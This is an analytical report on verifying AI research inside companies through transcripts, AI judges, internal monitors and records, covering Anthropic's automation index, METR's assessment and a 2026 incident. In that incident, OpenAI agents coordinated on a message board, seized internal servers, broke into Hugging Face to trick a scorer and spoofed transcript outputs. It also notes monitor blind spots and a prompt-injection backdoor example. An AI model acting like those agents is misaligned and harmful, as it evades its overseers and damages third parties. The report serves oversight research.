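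The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy roughly four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The refusals in the UK AISI study are better evidence for this than τ-Bench, since B4's behaviour would have spoiled its results even on good puzzles. A careful designer could have found many of τ-Bench's faults before any agent ran.

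Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, and an unexpected shortcut may not work there. They are responding to a critic who could also object that only results matter in the real world, so a shortcut is still a success. That objection is even weaker for an inspector, because an agreement might forbid a particular training method however good the resulting model is.

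The last objection is that long logs need AI judges, which need evaluation themselves, and so on without end. Reading logs repeatedly with the best models is also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis is imperfect, but argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent can still be a decent judge. They also expect an evaluator to learn more from reading a few logs closely than from spending the same money on extra test runs.

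Several of the paper's authors work at UK AISI or Transluce, and the case study used Transluce's software, so they have some stake in the conclusion. They also write for an evaluator who can get the full log. One of their principles is to confirm that the essential parts of the record are present before judging it. In an inspection, the developer would supply the record and could leave things out for good or bad reasons. Even METR's friendly study excluded transcripts with confidential information.

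### Errors when a model does the reading

The claim that judging is easier than acting holds best for narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 200 coding-agent runs. The judges agreed strongly with people on whether the agent had read certain files or damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect. An inspector might ask a narrow question, such as whether an agent downloaded a particular dataset, or one that depends on the whole project, such as whether forty experiments added up to forbidden research.

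An AI judge can also record a problem that is then lost in the surrounding software. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the AI judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge scored 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice", and the final check did not use those scores. The remedy was a better form and a working connection between the scores and the final check, but someone had to read the conversations to find the fault.

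Detection rates can mislead too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into correct agent runs and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not see them. It still appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of them, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often. A developer that reports how many violations its classifier catches should therefore also report how often the classifier flags runs that contain none.

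False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a forbidden experiment, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag about 109 transcripts, of which 9 are real violations. People could read that many, but with a million transcripts and the same rates, they would have about 10,900 to read, and the classifier would miss 100 violations.

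The inspector would also need to know the classifier's error rates on the developer's own agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these rates can depend on the transcripts a judge reads, so evaluators cannot generally assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. It recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities. An inspector would therefore have people read a random sample of transcripts, including ones that the classifier passed.

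Researchers with many transcripts to read take shortcuts that add errors. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for a single statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 for one statement would cost about £2,100, though successful runs are shorter and prices have since fallen. METR reduced the amount of text by having GPT-4o summarise transcripts, with instructions to describe the agent's actions in general terms and leave out individual tool calls. Such summaries suit an estimate of working time, but one could easily have described the sixteen blank replies in the Transluce example as "asked the user about product decisions".

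Some facts are missing from the transcript. In the Transluce study, Zhang could not see the full code, so it was sometimes unclear how much a skipped test mattered. In some sessions the user's reaction was the only evidence of the work's quality, and some users later withdrew their complaints.

### Reasoning that may not explain the action

A transcript may include the model's written reasoning, but the evidence is mixed on whether that reasoning causes what the agent does next. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on the question, including one in which reasoning models used hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which a model correctly stated that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then went that way anyway.

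Other experiments found a closer connection between a model's reasoning and its actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes tests on small models that had to act on files, some of which were locked. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning written for a version of the task with the opposite lock state. The next command from one model, Qwen3-8B, depended strongly on the substituted reasoning.

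The size of the mismatch also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the rate at which agents appeared to contradict their stated decisions varied by a factor of ten, depending on whether a simple program guessed the decision from free text or the agent marked it with an explicit tag. The agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but they often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning.

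An inspector can use reasoning text to decide where to look, as with the deleted test, and then check the commands and outputs. The inspector should not clear a suspicious experiment just because the agent's explanation sounds harmless. Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make an agent's misbehaviour detectable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

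## Anthropic's index of how much AI research is led by AI

Most of the transcripts in those studies came from tests or ordinary coding, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used records of its own AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of that research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to the report's R&D Automation Index, Claude led about 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

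Anthropic published the figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic set out its methods so that other companies could take the same measurements. An agreement to slow down could use numbers like these, so it matters how Anthropic produced them.

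### From work records to a percentage

A Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the procedure. Anthropic sampled internal work records from July 2026, messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and other documents, and compiled from them about 15,000 tasks that go into developing a model. It then grouped the tasks into 542 nodes at several levels of detail, with 378 specific kinds of task at the finest level and 164 broader categories above them. If every task belongs to one of the finest nodes, those nodes average about 40 tasks each.

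Claude then investigated how the company does each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned an automation level.

The levels come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through AI assistance, collaboration and leadership, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person only supervises. In the earlier learning-rate example, the work would probably count as collaboration if a researcher chose the schedule and the agent tested it. It would probably count as AI leadership if the agent also found the paper, chose the test and decided what to run next while a person looked on.

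No work that Anthropic measured reached AL5 in August. More than 90% was at the collaboration level or above, including the 26% that Claude led.

### What could move the 26%

The figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading, because roughly 64% of the work is at the collaboration level. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. The line also affects how fast the index rises, since many kinds of task may have been just short of it in February and needed only a small improvement to cross. Even so, if the same rater applied the same standard to both months, only very large errors could produce a jump from under 1% to 26%. The trend is therefore more believable than the level, as with Epoch AI's estimates for the Codex repository.

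A percentage of "work" also needs a unit. Choosing the training method for the next flagship model might take three people an afternoon, while fixing bugs in test scripts might account for a thousand tasks a month. The bug fixes dominate if the index counts tasks, but count for much less if it weights tasks by staff time or importance. An inspector would want the rating and weight for each of the 378 nodes, so they could recalculate the total with different weights.

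Using July records may raise the index. By July, agents were already doing a lot of the work, perhaps including small jobs that nobody would have bothered with in February. METR's staff used agents for such jobs, which would count as AI-led tasks in Anthropic's sample. Sampling documents may also raise the index, because it would tend to miss in-person conversations, most of which people presumably lead.

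### Anthropic's part in its own measurement

Anthropic chose the sample, wrote the software that logged the work, supplied the model that rated it, and decided what to publish. The figures may still be right, but an outsider would need a different kind of check for each step.

The rating would be the easiest to check. The second Claude model may share the first one's misreadings, so an inspector could have another company's model rate the same nodes and people rate a random sample. Judging by Epoch AI's Codex study, different models would probably agree more on the ranking of the nodes than on their exact levels.

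The sample is harder to check because an inspector would need to know which records Anthropic drew it from. If one research group kept its work on a separate system, the index would leave that group out, and an inspector could not tell this from the 542 nodes. More ratings of the same sample would not solve this completeness problem.

Anthropic's August risk report, which discusses how much AI is speeding up the company's research, shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.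 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement agreed with the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty around it, which readers could not have known without the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a survey about staff use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and broad questions. The index uses work records instead of survey answers, which avoids some of these problems.

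Anthropic could have reasons to want the index to err in either direction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and investors might welcome a high figure, but a high figure could also bring calls for tighter limits on its research.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty transcripts

Anthropic has about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platforms. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If both figures cover the same agents, each made about one decision every 80 seconds, which seems reasonable for software that reads files and runs commands.

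Two kinds of monitoring software check these agents. One examines each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or changes it if it looks dangerous. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or more than 20,000 in total. The other checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 of the most serious go to people. IT之家 also reports that the company marks between 0.1% and 0.2% of agent activity for further review.

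These rates are hard to combine because they use different units. If the 100,000 transcripts were the same 0.1% to 0.2% of activity, Anthropic would have 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each with only two to five decisions. Agents often make far more tool calls than that in one run, so "activity" probably doesn't mean whole transcripts, or "decision" doesn't mean a tool call. An inspector would need definitions of both before comparing Anthropic's rate with another company's.

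The counts cover agents on Anthropic's own systems, so they leave out the agents that its customers run. The phrase "main internal platforms" suggests that some internal agents are missing too. IT之家 does not specify whether a sub-agent counts separately from the agent that started it. The totals may also include work unrelated to AI research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that schedule meetings, and links the spread of agents to higher output in sales and contracts.

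Even a complete count of decisions would be a poor measure of how much research took place, because an agent makes one decision whether it submits a week-long training run or opens a file.

The blocking rate also doesn't reliably show whether research stayed within agreed limits. The monitor checks for dangerous actions, but an experiment on a forbidden training method could consist entirely of harmless-looking edits and commands. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Finding out which would require reviewing a random sample of transcripts, including ones the monitor passed.

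Anthropic has little choice but to let software read most of what its agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to display and monitor what the agents do. An outside inspector would have fewer staff and know less about the projects, and would probably depend on the same tools.

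### The compute split

Anthropic also published how it allocated its computing power from July 13 to July 20. About 6% of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety research. Within the part of that research and development done by AI, the safety share was about 12%.

Anthropic considers these shares conservative because they exclude research that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It also notes that safety research often needs far less compute than training a leading model, so the share of compute does not measure total effort.

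Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is true of total compute, since power meters, chip counts and cloud bills provide some evidence that the research team did not produce. The split between safety and capabilities is harder to verify because chip activity does not reveal a job's purpose, so the split depends on how each job is labeled, and Anthropic supplied the labels here.

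The sample also covers only one week, so a large training run that started or ended around July 13 could have changed the shares considerably.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. The resulting report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

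Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

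METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

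When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

This calculation does not require transcripts. Agent records could matter more for explaining what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of it, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Bot Mutiny lists data on AI use as part of the evidence, and this data probably came in part from agent frameworks or model servers. It does not list transcripts or experiment records,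 or show how much each kind of evidence contributed to the 80% estimate.

Benchmark scores could help an inspector check whether a company is complying with an agreement on how fast models may improve. The scores are harder for the company to inflate or hide if the inspector runs the tests. But they could not show whether the company had used a forbidden training method, since two methods can lead to the same score.

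Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

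METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any findings depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is more than they could learn from the public version of the August risk report. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. The redactions prevent outside experts, who might have interpreted the evidence differently, from examining it.

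The assessment also did not verify how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The gap is significant because, of the three things Anthropic measured in September, compute was the one it had singled out as easy to verify. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which would be less of a concern for an inspector with a legal right of entry.

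### Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators

IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls the September figures a prototype and accepts that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index.

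Embedding evaluators in the company would answer many of the objections to the index. An evaluator could take a new sample of tasks, rerun the ratings with a different model and ask staff about the nodes that looked wrong. If the evaluators came from several organisations, the company would find it harder to rely on one friendly reviewer.

The plan would not establish whether the records are complete. Internal risk teams also depend on what the company's software logged, so the evaluators would still have to check those logs against other records. The plan's value to the public would depend on who controls publication. If Anthropic keeps the redaction rights it had over METR's assessment, the evaluators may know a great deal that they cannot share.

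### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's measurements, reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

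OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 and Anthropic's ratio of six to one measure different things. OpenAI counts all agent running time in its research organisation, while Anthropic counts interactive agents and includes staff outside research. Neither ratio measures how much useful work an hour of agent time produced.

OpenAI classified the agents' tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning still accounted for very few of the tokens.

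That last finding is weaker evidence of human control than it may appear, because an agent can write 50,000 tokens of code to carry out a decision that took one sentence. If agents began choosing research directions, the share of tokens spent on planning might hardly change. Anthropic's index is better suited to detecting such a shift because it classifies tasks by who leads them, though it relies on a model's judgement to do so.

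OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

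The post acknowledges that OpenAI's figures for coding agents cover "most, but not all, usage" because the tools change so quickly. That is probably good enough for describing a trend, but an inspector looking for a hidden project would be most interested in the usage the figures omit.

OpenAI's compute records may be more useful to an inspector than its agent counts. On August 7 the company restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to models that the new rules did not cover. An agreement that limited one family of models could have the same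 effect, and an inspector who saw only the Astra figures would think research had slowed much more than it had. The episode also shows that one week of allocation data, like Anthropic's, reveals little about the rest of a year.

### What GovAI proposed that companies measure

Six months before either post, researchers led by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the measures work best together because no single one reliably tracks automation or its effects. For example, it would be worrying if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while people found more faults in AI-produced research.

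Several of the proposals have a rough counterpart in the companies' figures.

| GovAI's measure | Closest figure from Anthropic | Closest figure from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Claude leads 26% of research work, important or not | High-level planning is a very small share of agent tokens |
| How researchers spend their time | Six interactive agent hours per employee hour | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
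| Distribution of compute | 6% of research compute for safety in one week of July | Shifts between model classes in July and August |
| AI subversion incidents | One agent action in 47,000 blocked | No rate in the research-acceleration post |

These records only loosely match what the index is meant to measure. Agent hours do not show whether researchers now spend their time designing experiments or checking an agent's code. A blocked action may be a badly written command rather than an attempt at subversion, and a successful attempt might never trigger a block.

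Chan and colleagues also propose that companies keep lists of their AI systems' permissions. This is one of the easier measures to start with, and it could help inspectors check whether logs are complete. If a list shows that agents may submit training jobs to a certain cluster, an inspector can ask for the logs of those jobs and would notice if there were none.

The paper defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, partly because AI systems log their work extensively, which makes it easier to audit than the same work done by people. Automation could also widen the gap, since agents produce more experiments and code than people can review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge needed to spot errors. Anthropic's figures fit both arguments. The company can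 search its agents' work in a way it never could search its employees' work, but people examine only about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, including compute distribution and subversion incidents, and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Confidential reporting would weaken Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence, because competitors would not see it. But industry totals would be little use for enforcing an agreement, since one company could break a limit without visibly changing the total. The government body receiving the reports would still need each company's figures and some way to check them.

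## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: comparing records held by different parties

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured their agents' work from their own records. In July 2026, a security incident left more than one company with records of the same agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test was a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that normally block such work. The agents were not doing AI research, but they worked in sandboxes, called tools and left transcripts, as research agents do. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an account of what the agents did.

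### The sequence of events

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Artifactory is the internal server from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note for other agents on Artifactory during training | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity around May 26 |
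| June 26 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | Overloaded Artifactory until it became unavailable | OpenAI found the takeover on July 5 and rebuilt the server |
| July 8 | Reached the internet and started a new message board, a day after evaluations resumed | Nobody at OpenAI until after July 19 |
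| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19 | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the same day |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI on July 20, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

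### The records behind the three accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The company worked out how the intruder got in and which credentials it had touched. It also determined that an AI agent system was behind the intrusion, but could not identify the model.

Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains where the company got the log, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary at length. The agents had taken over a sandbox run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them and matched these with its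 own platform logs. The count covers only what Hugging Face could recover, and the company deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material. Its explanation of the agents' motive was an inference.

OpenAI held a much wider set of records. Its report draws on monitoring alerts, the preserved contents of Artifactory, files from an outside storage account the agents had used, and transcripts from training and evaluation. OpenAI used these to identify the two models that took part and to time many events to the minute. The report does not identify the record behind each entry in its timeline, so a reader often cannot tell whether a time comes from a server log or a transcript. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but the report does not specify which ones. In places OpenAI reports finding no evidence of further harm, but the strength of that finding depends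 on how complete its logs are.

OpenAI also held both main sources for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied them over six days at OpenAI. The investigators established how the agents organised themselves and what reasons the agents gave. They could not explain why many of the agents' runs ended together early on July 12, or rule out undetected tampering with the transcripts.

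### Purpose and coordination

Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions. METR found a somewhat different motive in the transcripts and messages: many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation seems better supported because it fits the agents' behaviour as well as their stated reasons. They had spent days working on ways to fool the scorer before turning to Hugging Face.

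The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" throughout, although the company had noticed that the attack came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent joined about ten hours after the board began and sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face's server logs could not have revealed any of this, because the agents organised the work on a server inside OpenAI.

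### What the second set of logs confirmed

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. This overlap is strong corroboration because each company had collected its evidence before it knew of the other's.

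A victim's logs can also confirm when something happened, and Hugging Face's servers recorded times independently. The transcripts that METR received had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Comparing the records also raises a question about timing. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 UTC on July 9, but OpenAI puts the first code execution in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30 that day. The earlier entries may be requests that ran no code, since the reconstruction includes submissions to an evaluation service as well as commands.

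An outside log would have been most useful where the transcripts were false. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and agents had to take visible steps to set up the trick, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

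Such a transcript could pass an integrity check, because the entry was already false when the framework wrote it and nobody changed it afterward. If a disguised command had reached Hugging Face, the platform's logs could have recorded the real request, but they would hold no trace of commands that stayed inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that its logs accurately stored the false output.

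### Unread records and missing ones

OpenAI had records of much of this activity long before it understood them. Ten weeks passed between the first note on Artifactory and the discovery on July 20. The models wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, but OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding agents, not on research workloads such as this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible given how explicit the agents were, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and METR did not check it.

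An alert would not necessarily have stopped the agents. In June, responders traced the suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff still said the run could continue. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board's importance. In both cases, people had read enough to see a problem but underestimated it.

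Hugging Face was much faster, though it may also have lost time. The agents first extracted confidential data from its servers early on Saturday, July 11, and continued until Monday. Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time of its first alert, but it describes a later change to ensure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

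Some evidence was publicly accessible for more than two months before outside researchers found it in September. It consisted of chains of shortened web links in which the agents had stored pieces of code. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the researchers decoded more than 80,000 payloads from these links. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones it had already found, but it had not known about this list of links.

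Other records were missing altogether. A container reset could erase an agent's recent activity from the transcript, and METR found that most of its transcripts had small gaps. The right to search existing records would help an inspector with unread transcripts, but preventing the gaps would require the power to make the developer change its logging software in advance.

Even investigators who wanted to read the records had trouble analysing them. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyse the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI lifted them. An inspector who depended on the developer's model would also need the developer to lift its filters.

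METR then used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material, using roughly $400,000 in free credits. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

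### METR's access and its limits

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for the message board's location.

METR tested the larger collection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The test is useful because the agent framework and Artifactory recorded the same messages separately. But it could not detect agents that never posted, and OpenAI supplied both records. The copy of the board dated from July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely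 that the agents had materially changed the messages but could not rule it out.

METR could interview researchers and ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR considers this kind of access necessary for such investigations, along with the ability to search training data for similar behaviour. The agreed scope excluded the activity in May, the takeover of OpenAI's systems after July 13, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the full extent of the breach. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

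Hugging Face's logs were not among METR's main sources, so METR's report does not match the 17,600 recovered actions with individual transcripts. Matching them could have revealed attacks by agents missing from OpenAI's selection, or commands that were disguised in a transcript.

OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, a much better result than in its separate work at Anthropic. But OpenAI had chosen to give the researchers access and, as Platformer points out, was under no obligation to publish this level of detail.

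### Research that never leaves the company

Hugging Face could corroborate part of OpenAI's account because the agents had entered its systems. It could not see the message board or the takeover of Artifactory, and outsiders would be equally unable to see most AI research inside a company. The agent in the earlier learning-rate example edits a script and trains a small model on the developer's cluster. If it downloaded the paper from a public website, the site might have a record of the download but not of the experiment. A dataset host's logs could help an inspector check where some training data came from, unless the developer had saved a local copy months before.

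The outside party also needs a reason to check its records. On May 26, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, which OpenAI considers an unrelated episode. Hugging Face's servers presumably logged those requests too, but users routinely create repositories. A research agent that downloaded a public dataset would attract even less attention.

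## AgentSight: recording an agent from the operating system

When an experiment stays on the developer's own machines, the operating system handles every program the agent starts and every file and network connection those programs open, so software can record these events without help from the agent framework. AgentSight, an open-source recorder, does this and tries to connect each event to the model reply that led to it.

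*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a gap between framework logs, which record an agent's stated intent in prompts, replies and tool calls, and system logs, which record the effects. In the paper's example, an agent is supposed to tidy up some code, but it reads a web page with hidden instructions and inserts a backdoor instead. The framework's log shows a successful "execute script" call, and the system log shows a shell writing to a file, which is routine. Someone with only one of these logs could not tell that the agent had stopped doing what the user wanted.

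### The kernel and eBPF

An ordinary program cannot read the disk or use the network by itself, so it uses a system call to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, do so. On Linux, for example, `openat2` opens a file, `connect` contacts another machine and `execve` runs a new program. A program can also start a child process, a separate running program that the kernel lists under its parent. Children can start their own children, so one typed command may produce a tree of processes.

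eBPF is a Linux technology that lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel. They run whenever the kernel or an application reaches a chosen point, such as a system call or a network event, as the project's *eBPF Documentation* explains. Before the kernel accepts one, a component called the verifier checks that it will finish and will not misuse memory, according to Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*. These checks protect the machine from a badly written recorder. They don't establish that the recorder captures everything it should.

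### Linking a reply to its effects

An agent usually encrypts its traffic with the model, so AgentSight reads the traffic at the library that encrypts and decrypts messages on the agent's machine. It attaches eBPF probes to the library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. This captures the prompts and replies without changing the agent. It would not reveal the encrypted reasoning that Codex receives, because that reasoning is still encrypted after the library decrypts the message.

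Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy machine produces too many of these events to keep, so a filter in the kernel passes on only those from the agent and its descendants.

AgentSight then uses three signals to link the two streams:

- **Process ancestry:** the event came from the agent or from a process that descends from it.
- **Timing:** the event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model.
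- **Content:** a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in a system call.

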